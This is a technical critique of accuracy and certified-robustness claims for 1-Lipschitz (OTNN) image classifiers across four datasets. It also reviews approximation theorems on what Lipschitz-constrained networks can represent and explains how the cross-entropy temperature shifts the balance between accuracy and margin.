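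Serrurier and colleagues acknowledge that the newer loss gains accuracy at the expense of robustness, but they give no robustness figure for either version. The 72.2% network may therefore have been much harder to fool, or only slightly harder. The accuracy gap on this dataset is either zero or 16 points, depending on how much robustness one requires.

The unconstrained accuracy of 88.5% is also low for this dataset. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017), which introduced the dataset, reports 89.7% for its best support vector machine, an older method that uses no deep learning and draws a single boundary with the widest possible margin. A network with eleven convolutions would normally do better.

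Other convolutional networks have scored higher on FashionMNIST than the unconstrained network of Serrurier and colleagues. Zalando Research, which maintains the dataset, lists results submitted by users. Without augmentation or other preprocessing, VGG16, a standard 16-layer network, reached 93.5%, and a network with five convolutions and batch normalisation reached 93.1%. One with two convolutions and fewer than 100,000 parameters reached 92.5%. The network of Serrurier and colleagues has about 4.7 million weights, judging by its layer sizes, and belongs to the same family of designs as VGG16. The maintainers have not checked the submissions, and the list includes weaker convolutional networks, one of them at 87.6%. Still, several independent entries scored between 92% and 94%, so the baseline was probably about five points below what its architecture can reach.

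It isn't clear what caused the five-point shortfall. Serrurier and colleagues list 50,000 training images, while the full training set has 60,000, so they may have kept 10,000 for validation. They used no augmentation, but the entries quoted above were also trained without it. They cut the learning rate to 1/500 of its starting value after 75 of the 200 epochs, which may have stopped progress early if they used this schedule for both networks.

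The difference between 93.5% and 88.6% isn't the true gap either, because better training might have helped the OTNN too. The experiment shows that a 1-Lipschitz network can match a mediocre ordinary network on small greyscale images, but not whether it can match a good one.

### CelebA

Serrurier and colleagues used 22 of CelebA's yes-or-no labels, many of which are rarely positive. Only 4% of the test faces have a moustache and 2% are bald. A classifier that always answers "no" is 96% accurate on moustaches, so they report sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of positive examples, such as faces with a moustache, that the network labels correctly. Specificity is the same share for negative examples.

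For the OTNN, the paper reports an average sensitivity of 81% and specificity of 82%. These are swapped, since its per-label table averages to 82.2% sensitivity and 81.4% specificity. The paper gives no averages for the unconstrained network, which a reader needs to judge its claim that the results are "comparable". Averaging that network's 22 rows gives 76.2% sensitivity and 94.1% specificity, so it misses more positives than the OTNN but raises far fewer false alarms.

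Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, is 85.1% for the unconstrained network and 81.8% for the OTNN, a gap of 3.4 points before rounding. Plain accuracy weights sensitivity and specificity by how common positives and negatives are. With the test set's label frequencies, it is about 93% for the unconstrained network and 82% for the OTNN, a gap of 11 points. By this measure, the OTNN is barely better than a classifier that always gives the more common answer, which would score 79%.

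The moustache label shows how the two measures can give different results. In an example with 10,000 test faces, 400 have a moustache and 9,600 do not. The unconstrained network has a sensitivity of 47% and a specificity of 99%, so it detects 188 of the 400 moustaches and wrongly reports 96 others. It classifies 188 + 9,504 faces correctly, or 96.9%. The OTNN has a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 76%, so it detects 344 moustaches but wrongly reports 2,304 others. It classifies 344 + 7,296 faces correctly, or 76.4%. The table gives the same calculation for eyeglasses, which 6% of the test faces wear.

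| Per 10,000 faces | Mustache, unconstrained | Mustache, OTNN | Eyeglasses, unconstrained | Eyeglasses, OTNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 400 | 400 | 600 | 600 |
| Positives found | 188 | 344 | 576 | 480 |
| False alarms | 96 | 2,304 | close to 0 | 1,034 |
| Balanced accuracy | 73% | 81% | 98% | 84.5% |
| Plain accuracy | 96.9% | 76.4% | 99.8% | 88.5% |

On moustaches, the OTNN is 8 points ahead by balanced accuracy but about 20 points behind by plain accuracy. On eyeglasses, it is behind by both. The difference comes from the decision threshold, the score above which a network predicts that the attribute is present. Lowering the threshold produces more true positives but also more false positives, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

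Cross-entropy trained the unconstrained network's output to behave like a probability, and the usual threshold for answering "yes" is 50%. Only 4% of faces have moustaches, so the network needs strong evidence to answer "yes" and misses many moustaches. This is the right policy for minimizing total mistakes. The OTNN learned with the hKR loss, part of which compares the average score of the positives with that of the negatives. In that part, the 4% of faces with moustaches count as much as the other 96%, which probably made the OTNN more likely to answer "yes" on rare labels.

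The other labels fit this account. On twelve of the 22, each network is better on one of the two numbers and worse on the other, and in all twelve the unconstrained network leans towards the more common answer. That answer is "no" for eleven of these labels and "yes" for the twelfth, "young", which applies to 76% of the test faces.

On the remaining ten labels, including eyeglasses, the unconstrained network is at least as good on both sensitivity and specificity and better on at least one. Changing the OTNN's threshold would not close the gap, because moving a threshold cannot raise both together. The OTNN does not beat the unconstrained network on both measures for any label.

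The moustache result's gaps in plain and balanced accuracy also depend heavily on the threshold. If the OTNN's threshold were raised until it never predicted "yes", its plain accuracy would be 96%, so with the best threshold it would trail the unconstrained network's reported accuracy by at most one point. Likewise, a lower threshold could raise the unconstrained network's balanced accuracy, perhaps beyond the OTNN's 81%.

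A rough calculation suggests that it would. It assumes that, for each network, the scores of faces with and without moustaches follow two bell curves of equal width. The unconstrained network's sensitivity of 47% puts the threshold 0.08 standard deviations above the mean score of faces with moustaches, and its specificity of 99% puts it 2.33 above the mean of those without, so the two means are 2.25 standard deviations apart. The same reasoning gives 1.08 + 0.71 = 1.79 for the OTNN. With the threshold halfway between the means, sensitivity and specificity would both be 87% for the unconstrained network and 81% for the OTNN.

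Doing this for every label (and counting a printed specificity of 1.00 as 0.995) puts the unconstrained network ahead on all 22, with an average balanced accuracy of about 90% against 82% for the constrained network. The gap grows from 3.4 points to nearly eight, though the larger figure is only an estimate because real scores may not follow bell curves. The 3.4-point gap probably understates the difference, because it compares the networks on balanced accuracy when the unconstrained one was tuned for total errors and the constrained one for something closer to balance.

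Serrurier and colleagues could have avoided the problem by plotting sensitivity against specificity at every threshold. This requires no retraining and doesn't weaken the OTNN's guarantee, because if f is 1-Lipschitz then so is f − t for any fixed threshold t. The certified radius becomes |f(x) − t|.

### Cat vs Dog

The two-point gap in accuracy means the OTNN's error rate is twice the unconstrained network's, 4% compared with 2%. On the 5,800 test images, that is about 232 mistakes for the OTNN and 116 for the unconstrained network. Because the percentages are rounded, the true ratio of error rates could be anything from 1.4 to 3.

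The choice of test images is unlikely to have produced the gap. If the networks made their mistakes independently, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3 points, and the smallest gap consistent with the rounding is one point, about three times as large. Variation between training runs could be larger than this standard error. "Comparable" is a fair description for uses where mistakes matter little, but less so where each mistake has serious consequences.

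### ImageNet

On ImageNet, the OTNN reached 67% accuracy and the unconstrained ResNet50 reached 75%. This eight-point gap is far too large to be noise on a test set of this size, so the word "comparable" doesn't fit. The paper's conclusion goes further, calling OTNNs the first large provably 1-Lipschitz models that "match state-of-the-art results on large problems". In *Building explainable and robust neural networks by using Lipschitz constraints*, the slides for an undated talk, Serrurier calls the larger OTNN's 70% "state of the art accuracy". That may have been true among 1-Lipschitz networks, but it was not true among all networks, since the paper's own comparison of saliency maps includes two models with accuracies above 85%.

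An ordinary ResNet50 can do better than the 75% baseline. That figure is close to the 74.9% listed for ResNet50 by Keras, the TensorFlow interface that distributes pretrained models like the baseline. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained the same architecture with newer optimisation methods and augmentation, and it reached 80.4% with no extra data. They published the recipe because researchers kept using ResNet50 baselines with outdated training.

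The OTNN is 13.4 points behind Wightman and colleagues' network. Some of that gap comes from the training recipe, not the Lipschitz constraint. It is hard to say how much without putting equal effort into training the OTNN, whose 40 epochs with hand-set learning rates were surely not the best possible recipe. Much of what Wightman and colleagues changed was augmentation, which tends to help constrained networks less, so the gap between two well-trained networks might be wider than eight points. This is a guess that these experiments did not test.

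The larger OTNN, with about 50 million parameters, reached 70%. This narrows the gap to five points, but the unconstrained network in that comparison has only 25 million parameters. The downloadable models give a rough idea of how much an unconstrained network would gain from the same increase. ResNet101 has 44.7 million parameters and an accuracy of 76.4%, and ResNet152 has 60.4 million and 76.6%. The comparison is loose because these networks are deeper, while the larger OTNN is wider, but six to seven points is a better estimate of the gap at equal stored parameters.

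### How much certified robustness the networks had

Serrurier and colleagues report no certified robust accuracy on any of the four datasets. They describe OTNNs as certifiably robust, which is correct in the sense that anyone can compute a radius from the scores, but they don't say how large the radii were, or for how many images. DEEL, the project that develops the DEEL.LIP library, documents a function that computes certified accuracy for a binary classifier, with a default radius of 36/255. Cat vs Dog is a binary task, so computing its certified accuracy would take one pass through the test images.

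The closest result to a robustness measurement comes from a test of explanations, which measures how large an adversarial change must be if the attacker may alter only the pixels that an explanation marks as most important. With gradients as the explanation, the OTNN scored 11.64 on CelebA and the unconstrained network scored 7.38. On FashionMNIST, they scored 2.29 and 1.21. The OTNNs appear harder to fool, and Serrurier and colleagues attribute the difference to the OTNNs' greater robustness. But these distances cannot be used as certified radii, because restricting the attacker to certain pixels makes attacks harder, and a better attack might need a smaller change.

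The margin m in the hKR loss indicates roughly what certified radii the training aimed for. In the multi-class version, the hinge term stops penalising an image once the true class scores at least m and every other class scores at most −m. An image that just meets this target has a gap of 2m between its two highest scores. On ImageNet m was 0.05, so the gap is 0.10. Because the last layer of the OTNN bounds all the scores jointly, the certified radius is this gap divided by √2, or about 0.071.

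Whether 0.071 is large or small depends on the pixel scale. If pixels run from 0 to 1, it is half the usual test radius of 36/255. But Serrurier and colleagues state that for ImageNet and Cat vs Dog they used the standard ResNet preprocessing, without normalising to the range from 0 to 1. TensorFlow's standard function for this, *tf.keras.applications.resnet.preprocess_input*, takes pixel values from 0 to 255 and subtracts the average of each colour channel "without scaling". Subtracting a constant doesn't change distances, so the usual test radius becomes 36 on this scale, and certifying it requires a margin of 36 × 1.414, or 50.9. The hinge term was satisfied by a margin of 0.10, about 500 times smaller.

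A radius of 0.071 on the 0-to-255 scale excludes no real attack on an 8-bit image, because the smallest possible change has length 1.

The table converts the hinge targets to the 0-to-1 scale. Cat vs Dog has a single output, so a Cat vs Dog image that just meets the target has a certified radius of m. The table omits CelebA because the paper gives m = 1 for it without stating the pixel scale.

| Dataset | m | Pixel scale | Certified radius at the hinge target, converted to the 0-to-1 scale |
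|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.71 |
| Cat vs Dog | 18 | 0 to 255 | 0.071 |
| ImageNet | 0.05 | 0 to 255 | 0.00028 |

These are targets, not measurements. Some images fall short of the target, and others exceed it because the other term of the loss still favors larger scores after the hinge term has dropped out. On ImageNet, however, the hinge term had a weight of 500 against 1 for the other term, so training was almost entirely directed at getting images past a tiny margin. The loss also multiplies the scores of the wrong classes by 200 before comparing them to determine which classes to emphasize. This suggests small margins too, since a factor that large is useful only if the scores differ by hundredths rather than tens. It is therefore unlikely that many ImageNet images had margins near 50, though only the scores themselves could rule it out.

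The eight-point gap on ImageNet is therefore the difference in accuracy between a downloaded ResNet50 and a 1-Lipschitz one trained with a loss that required almost no certified radius. It doesn't measure the drop in accuracy needed for a guarantee at 36/255. Requiring a larger radius would probably have lowered accuracy further. Later ImageNet studies are a better guide to that drop because they report certified accuracy directly.

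The OTNN was less accurate, but its saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a score, agreed better with the regions that people consider important. On ImageNet, Serrurier and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.54 for the OTNN and 0.57 for the larger one, compared with 0.33 for an ordinary ResNet50. Someone who wants readable explanations may accept losing eight points of accuracy, even if every certificate is useless.

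For certified robustness, the two-point gap on Cat vs Dog is more informative than the eight-point gap on ImageNet. The hinge target for Cat vs Dog is 18, half the usual test radius, so the network was at least trained towards margins of a relevant size. On FashionMNIST, the target is five times the usual radius, and the OTNN still matched its baseline. However, its accuracy was 88.6% and its hinge weight was only 5 or 10 (the appendix gives both values), so many images may have fallen well short of the target margin.

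## Whether a Lipschitz constraint limits what a classifier can represent

Béthune and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz constraint does not rule out any decision boundary for a classifier. They are replying to Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), who held that Lipschitz methods have "representational limitations". Such limitations might explain the eight-point gap on ImageNet. If no 1-Lipschitz network could represent the decision boundary of an ordinary ResNet50, better losses and longer training could never close the gap.

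### The rescaling argument

Their argument builds on the rescaling described earlier and has three premises:

1. Any ordinary network g has some finite Lipschitz constant L.
2. The function g/L, which divides every score by L, is 1-Lipschitz.
3. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which one is highest.

So g/L assigns every input to the same class as g. Since g could be any network, 1-Lipschitz functions can represent every decision boundary that ordinary networks can.

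The second and third premises are simple arithmetic. The first holds for networks built from linear layers, convolutions and the usual activation functions. Attention layers, which weight parts of the input by how well they match one another, are an exception because they can become arbitrarily steep as the inputs grow. But pixel values are bounded, and the constant only has to be finite over images that can occur.

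This conclusion applies only to classification. In regression the output value has to be right, so a limit on slope matters. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, give the example of x², which a 1-Lipschitz network cannot approximate arbitrarily well because the slope of x² exceeds 1 when x exceeds ½. A classifier needs only the right sign or the right ranking of scores, which a function with a small slope can provide.

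### Classes separated by a positive distance

The rescaling argument starts from an existing network, but Béthune and colleagues also prove a result that starts from the data. If there are two classes, and every example of one lies more than some distance ε from every example of the other, then some 1-Lipschitz network classifies all the examples correctly.

The proof uses the signed distance function. The boundary consists of the points equally far from both classes, and f(x) is the distance from x to that boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving x by some distance cannot change f(x) by more than that distance, so f is 1-Lipschitz. Every example is more than ε/2 from the boundary, so a network that approximates f to within ε/2 gives every example the right sign. Such a network exists if there is no limit on its size.

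The signed distance function also gives the best possible certificates for its boundary, because |f(x)| is exactly the distance to the nearest change of prediction. The data still limit the size of these certificates. If two examples of different classes are a distance D apart and a classifier classifies both correctly, their certified radii cannot add up to more than D.

The decision boundary of a Lipschitz-constrained classifier can be very intricate. Béthune and colleagues trained a constrained network with layers of width 128 to reproduce the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, an almost fractal curve, and the network fitted the sharp corners closely.

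Any finite training set satisfies the separation condition unless two identical images have different labels. Whether the condition holds for all the images a classifier might encounter is an empirical question, and Béthune and colleagues cite evidence that it does for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also show that when classes overlap, so that no classifier can be perfect, 1-Lipschitz networks can still get arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy.

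### Memorising random labels

These proofs do not establish how large the network must be. Béthune and colleagues also trained a constrained network of modest size to memorise CIFAR-100 with random labels. The network had two orthogonal layers of 1,024 units with GroupSort2, followed by a normalised output layer, and it reached 99.96% training accuracy.

That network was trained with cross-entropy. Another, trained with the hKR loss, reached 99.8% training accuracy and certified 91% of the training images at a radius of 36/255, compared with 38.2% for the cross-entropy network. Both classified only 1% of validation images correctly, no better than guessing. So a network can have large certified radii around its training images without learning anything useful about new ones.

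Random labels follow no pattern, so the network had to fit each image individually. This is good evidence that the constraint leaves a network of this size plenty of capacity. However, the network was large for the task, with about 3.2 million free parameters (counted as before), or 65 for each of the 50,000 training images. The experiment also included no unconstrained network, so it doesn't show whether one could have done the same with fewer units. And memorising labels is different from representing the regularities that a classifier needs for new images.

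### Whether a constrained network can compute the rescaled function

The function g/L always exists, but people train networks with a constraint on every layer. A constrained network with the same depth and width as g may be unable to compute g/L.

If g is a plain stack of ReLU layers, a constrained network of the same shape can make the same predictions. Multiplying the input of ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. One can therefore divide each weight matrix of g by its spectral norm and adjust the biases to match. This only divides the final scores by the product of the norms, P, so every layer satisfies the constraint and every prediction is unchanged. The same method works for GroupSort2. Limiting the spectral norms to 1 therefore removes no decision boundary from such networks, even at a fixed depth and width.

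Dividing g by P does reduce the network's margin. P is often far larger than L, so the network's certificates can be as useless as those of the rescaled ResNet50 described earlier.

Orthogonal layers are more restrictive, because dividing a matrix by its norm does not make it orthogonal. At a fixed size, they can exclude some decision boundaries. For example, a network with four inputs, one GroupSort2 layer of width 4 and a single output has two pairs of units, and each pair swaps its order along a flat surface in the input space. An orthogonal weight matrix has perpendicular rows, which makes the two surfaces perpendicular as well, whereas an unconstrained layer can place them at any angle.

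Both networks can represent a boundary shaped like a four-sided pyramid, with one side for each combination of swaps. In the orthogonal network, the pyramid's cross-section is always a rhombus, while in the unconstrained network it can be any parallelogram. An orthogonal layer of width 8 doesn't have this restriction, because only its columns must be perpendicular, not its rows. Networks of equal width therefore don't always represent the same set of boundaries, although this example doesn't show that the difference matters for photographs.

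### The absolute value function

The absolute value function, |x|, shows how a constrained network can lose margin while keeping its boundary. One GroupSort2 pair computes |x| exactly, as explained earlier. A ReLU network whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 cannot. Anil and colleagues proved that such a network is linear if its slope has magnitude 1 almost everywhere, and |x| has such a slope but is not linear.

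With one hidden layer, the largest multiple of |x| that the ReLU network can compute is ½|x|, however wide the layer is. Suppose it computes k|x|. Units with positive incoming weights produce the slope on the right, and units with negative incoming weights produce the slope on the left. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sizes of the two slopes add up to at most the product of the lengths of the incoming and outgoing weight vectors. Both lengths are at most 1, so 2k ≤ 1.

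Now suppose the task is to decide whether |x| is greater than 1. The GroupSort2 network can use the score |x| − 1, and the ReLU network can use ½|x| − ½. These scores have the same sign everywhere, so the two classifiers are equally accurate. The input x = 3 is a distance of 2 from the boundary. The GroupSort2 network certifies the full radius of 2, but the ReLU network certifies only 1.

With more complicated functions, the loss of slope can also change the shape. Anil and colleagues trained constrained networks to reproduce three cones of slope 1. As training pushed the ReLU networks toward steeper cones, they distorted the shape, which multiplying the output by a constant cannot repair. Anil and colleagues also trained 10-Lipschitz networks on MNIST. The steepest slope they observed in the ReLU network was about 8. In ReLU networks with tighter constraints, up to 10% of the units were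 active for every image and so did no nonlinear processing. Anil and colleagues say it isn't clear how much this reduces what the network can represent.

### What the approximation theorems assume

An approximation theorem shows that a family of networks can approximate any function in some class to within any chosen error. *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (2020) shows that networks with one hidden layer can approximate every L-Lipschitz function with a single output, if the only requirement is that the whole network be L-Lipschitz. But practical networks constrain each layer separately, and this smaller family requires separate theorems.

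Anil and colleagues proved that constrained networks with GroupSort2 activations can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. If two such networks compute f and h, a single larger network can run them side by side and sort their outputs, which gives the larger and the smaller of f and h at every input. Repeatedly combining simple linear functions in this way produces the approximation.

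The larger network must also satisfy the constraint, and this limits which norms the theorem can use. Anil and colleagues require the absolute values in each row of a later weight matrix to sum to at most 1. Stacking two such matrices leaves their row sums unchanged, so the combined matrix also satisfies the constraint. But two matrices of spectral norm 1 applied to the same input can have a spectral norm of √2 when stacked. The theorem therefore did not cover the spectral norm, a case Anil and colleagues left open. Béthune and colleagues relied on the theorem for their result on separated classes, but they trained networks with orthogonal matrices, for which they acknowledged that no such theorem existed.

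Murari and colleagues studied residual networks with blocks of the form

x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), where 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖².

This design differs from the weighted averages described earlier. Each block is 1-Lipschitz, and it can compare two values because max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x). Their first theorem places no separate limit on the first layer, so it doesn't cover the networks people use in practice, which limit that layer's norm to 1. Their second theorem constrains every layer and needs a width of only three more than the number of inputs (3,075 for a 32-by-32 colour image), but the depth is still unlimited.

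The most general result is in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (Goujon, 2026), which proved that plain ReLU networks with spectral norms of at most 1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, with any number of outputs. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof. A month earlier, Brau and colleagues had described the case of several outputs as unknown. That case matters for classifiers with many classes, which have one output per class.

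The proof starts with a finite set of inputs xᵢ and their target outputs yᵢ. It places each input in a larger space as (xᵢ, 0) and turns it towards (0, yᵢ) in J small steps. ReLU layers can approximate each step, but only if the points also shrink by a factor of cos(π/2J). The fraction of the target that remains at the end is

cos(π/2J)ᴶ,

which is 50% for two steps, 88% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Smaller steps waste less of the slope, so a deep enough ReLU network can come as close to |x| as one likes, though it never reaches it. Each step may itself take many layers.

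The theorem extends to GroupSort2. *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (Ducotterd, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) showed that under the same constraint, GroupSort2 networks can represent everything ReLU networks can, and more. The advantage of GroupSort2 is therefore in what it can represent exactly or with few layers. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* compares activation functions by the stricter standard of which piecewise-linear 1-Lipschitz functions each can express exactly.

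| Theorem | Network | Limit on the weights | Outputs | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | GroupSort2 | Rows of length at most 1 in the first matrix, absolute row sums of at most 1 in the others | One | Unlimited width and depth |
| Murari and colleagues, first theorem | Residual blocks with ReLU | Spectral norm of at most 1, except in the first layer | One | Unlimited width and depth |
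| Murari and colleagues, second theorem | Residual blocks with ReLU and linear layers between them | Separate norm limits for the parts of each matrix | One | Width fixed at inputs plus 3, unlimited depth |
| Goujon | ReLU | Spectral norm of at most 1 | Any number | Unlimited width and depth |

All four theorems measure changes in the input by Euclidean distance and let the network grow until the error is small enough. A matched comparison fixes the number of layers and their widths in advance, and none of the theorems gives the error of a constrained network of a given size, such as one with eleven convolutions and one dense layer. The sizes that the theory guarantees are sufficient are also far larger than those used in practice. The construction in *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer, 2026) needs a number of parameters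 that grows as ε to the power −q to reach an error of ε for functions of q inputs with bounded slope. Real images are much more regular than the worst case, so practical networks can be far smaller, but the theorems don't establish how much smaller. Goujon adds that approximation results don't show how well such networks can be trained.

### Limits that remain at any size under the maximum norm

Some researchers measure an adversarial change by the maximum norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. A layer is 1-Lipschitz in this norm if the absolute values in each row of its weight matrix add up to at most 1. According to González-Sanz and colleagues, Huster, Chiang and Chadha proved that ReLU networks under this constraint cannot approximate |x| arbitrarily well, however wide or deep they are. GroupSort2 networks under the same constraint can compute it exactly.

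*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* extends the negative result to every activation function that acts on one unit at a time. It considers inputs whose d entries are all 0 or 1. Any two different inputs are then 1 apart in the maximum norm, so a suitable 1-Lipschitz function can classify them all with a certified radius of ½. But for any non-constant rule that depends only on how many entries are 1, there is a set of inputs on which no Lipschitz-constrained network with such an activation function can certify a radius above 1/(2d).

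The rule "at least one entry is 1" shows why. A linear unit that treats all d entries equally can give each a weight of at most 1/d, so changing one entry from 0 to 1 raises its output by only 1/d. A threshold halfway up then leaves a radius of 1/(2d). The function that returns the largest entry rises by 1 for the same change, which gives a radius of ½. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the two radii are about 0.0006 and 0.5. An activation such as |x| keeps its slope everywhere and still doesn't help, so lost slope cannot be the whole explanation.

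Sorting avoids the barrier, but GroupSort2 compares only two values at a time, so each layer can only halve the number of candidates for the largest value. Finding the largest of 3,072 inputs therefore takes more than 12 layers, however wide they are. Some functions of d binary inputs need a depth proportional to d.

These limits seem to matter in practice. On MNIST at a maximum-norm radius of 0.3, the GroupSort network in the paper's experiments had only trivial certified accuracy, while a network designed to use the full sorted order reached 93.40%. The two designs also differ in how easy they are to train, so expressive power may not explain the whole gap in accuracy.

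These results do not carry over directly to the accuracy gaps on FashionMNIST, CelebA, Cat vs Dog and ImageNet, where the constraint was on Euclidean distance. Goujon's construction depends on rotating the inputs. A rotation preserves Euclidean length, but the absolute row sums of its matrix can reach the square root of the number of inputs, which the maximum-norm constraint forbids.

### How much of a measured gap expressive power could explain

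Some 1-Lipschitz function has exactly the same decision boundary as the unconstrained network, so a 1-Lipschitz classifier can match that network's clean accuracy. A constrained network could still be less accurate because it is too small to represent that boundary with orthogonal layers, or because training doesn't find the boundary.

Chiron and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment helps show how large the first effect could be. Loosening the Lipschitz bound from 1 to 128 raised their constrained network's accuracy by 25.4 points. Both versions can draw the same boundaries, because multiplying every layer by a constant only multiplies the scores, provided the shortcuts are scaled too. The difference must therefore come from training. Limited expressive power is one possible cause of the remaining 4.4-point gap between the looser network and the unconstrained one.

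Training accuracy can narrow down the causes further. If a constrained network classifies almost all its training images correctly but does worse than its counterpart on test images, it had enough capacity to fit the training labels. Low training accuracy is harder to interpret, since limited capacity, an unsuitable loss and unfinished training can all produce it. Widening the network tests for limited capacity only if researchers also retune the loss and training time. The wider OTNN's three-point gain on ImageNet is consistent with limited capacity, but ordinary networks usually improve with size too.

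Limited expressive power is a more plausible explanation for low certified accuracy. To certify the largest possible radius, a network's score must rise with a slope close to 1 all the way from the decision boundary to the image. Anil and colleagues tested this ability on pairs of point distributions designed so that the best 1-Lipschitz function separates their average scores by exactly 1. In 512 dimensions, a three-layer GroupSort2 network achieved a separation of 0.72 and a seven-layer one 0.88. The corresponding ReLU networks achieved 0.46 and 0.49, while networks that sorted each whole layer reached 1.00 at both depths. Because these are results of training, the architectures with lower scores may be able to represent larger separations than they achieved. Still, the results show that a network of practical size may produce much less margin than the constraint allows, even if it comes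 from a family that can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

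## How the loss function sets the balance between accuracy and margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can represent the same decision boundaries as an unconstrained one, but it is trained to minimize the loss, and the function with the smallest loss need not be the most accurate. Under cross-entropy, these two functions can differ greatly when the constraint keeps the scores from growing.

### Why the same loss has different effects

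For a network with a single output f(x) and labels y = ±1, cross-entropy on one example is

log(1 + exp(−τ·y·f(x))).

The temperature τ multiplies the score, and most software sets τ to 1. A score of zero gives a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The loss approaches zero only as the score grows without limit on the correct side of zero.

Once an unconstrained network classifies all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further just by enlarging its scores. Béthune and colleagues proved that the Lipschitz constant goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero. When they trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, the largest spectral norm among its weight matrices grew fivefold in 25 epochs, while validation accuracy stayed at around 99%.

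The loss of a 1-Lipschitz network has a minimum above zero, because if two images of different classes are a distance D apart, their scores can differ by at most D. Near that minimum, the limit on the network's slope means that fitting some training examples better makes the fit worse for others.

A small example shows how minimizing the loss can leave a hard example misclassified. Suppose nine cats sit at position 0 on a line and one dog sits at 0.2, and a positive score means "dog". An unconstrained network can give the cats −10 and the dog +10, for a total loss of about 0.0005. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the two scores can differ by at most 0.2. To classify all ten animals correctly, the network must give the cats a score between −0.2 and 0, which makes the total loss at least 6.08. The minimum total loss is only 3.07, reached when the cats score −2.22 and the dog scores −2.02. A network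 trained to this minimum misclassifies the dog and has a certified radius of 2.22 for every cat.

At τ = 20, the minimum moves to −0.164 for the cats and +0.036 for the dog. All ten predictions are now correct, with much smaller certified radii. The dog's output changes from negative to positive at τ = ln(17)/0.2, or about 14.2.

During training, each example influences the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + exp(τ·y·f(x))), where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1, an example with a score of 0.5 on the correct side has a factor of 0.38, and one that is wrong by 0.1 has a factor of 0.52, so a few easy examples outweigh a hard one. At τ = 20, the factors are 0.00005 and 0.88, so the easy example has almost no influence. An unconstrained network gets the same effect at any temperature by enlarging its scores.

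With ten classes, the default temperature suits the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network even less well. Suppose the true class leads each of the nine others by 0.20, which is enough to certify a radius of 36/255. At τ = 1, cross-entropy gives the true class a probability of only 12%. The loss is 2.12, barely below the 2.30 for a network that gives every class the same score.

### Temperature and the permitted Lipschitz constant

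Raising the temperature has the same effect as loosening the Lipschitz constraint. The temperature enters the loss only through the product τf(x), so the loss of f at temperature τ equals the loss of g = τf at temperature 1. If f is 1-Lipschitz, then g is τ-Lipschitz, and every τ-Lipschitz function is τ times some 1-Lipschitz function. Minimising the loss at temperature τ over 1-Lipschitz functions therefore gives the same classifier as minimising the loss at temperature 1 over τ-Lipschitz functions.

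The certified radii are also the same. In the example, the 20-Lipschitz version gives the cats a score of −3.28, and dividing its absolute value by 20 gives the same radius of 0.164.

The pixel scale matters in the same way. If pixel values run from 0 to 256 instead of 0 to 1, every distance between images is 256 times larger, and a 1-Lipschitz network can separate their scores by 256 times as much. A temperature of 1 on the 0-to-256 scale is therefore equivalent to a temperature of 256 on the 0-to-1 scale. If a paper reports only that it used the default temperature, readers can't tell how tight the constraint was without also knowing the pixel scale.

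### The two extremes

At a high enough temperature τ, the 1-Lipschitz function with the smallest cross-entropy makes no training errors. Suppose some 1-Lipschitz function gives each of n training examples a score of at least c on the correct side. Its total loss is at most n·log(1 + exp(−τc)), which shrinks to zero as τ grows, while any function that gets even one example wrong has a loss of at least log 2. For 50,000 examples, τ = 11.2/c is high enough. This guarantee does not extend to new images, and Béthune and colleagues warn that a high temperature can lead to overfitting.

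At low temperatures, log(1 + exp(−z)) is close to log 2 − z/2, so minimising the loss amounts to maximising the average of y·f(x). This is the average certified radius, with misclassified examples counted as negative. When the two classes are equally common, the maximum is half the Wasserstein distance between them. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the examples of one class must move to turn them into the other. Béthune and colleagues call the function that attains the maximum the Wasserstein classifier, and it can be a very poor classifier even though it has the largest average margin of any 1-Lipschitz function.

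Béthune and colleagues prove this with points on a line. Twenty points of class A sit at 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 76, and twenty of class B sit at 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 79. To maximise the average margin, the score must rise by 3 over the three units from each A to the B on its right. It can fall by at most 1 over the one unit to the next A, so it drifts upwards and no single threshold separates the classes. The function f(x) = x is one optimum, with an average margin of 1.5. With the best threshold, it classifies 21 of the 40 points correctly (52.5%). (They give this as the limit, but an optimum whose score falls between the pairs gets 22.) The signed distance to the true boundary classifies all 40 points correctly, but its average margin is only 0.55.

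### What temperature did on CIFAR-10

Béthune and colleagues trained one constrained network, with six convolutions and 1.6 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 at six temperatures. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and training used no data augmentation.

| Temperature τ (multiplies the scores) | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% |
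| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| 1 (default) | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% |
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% |

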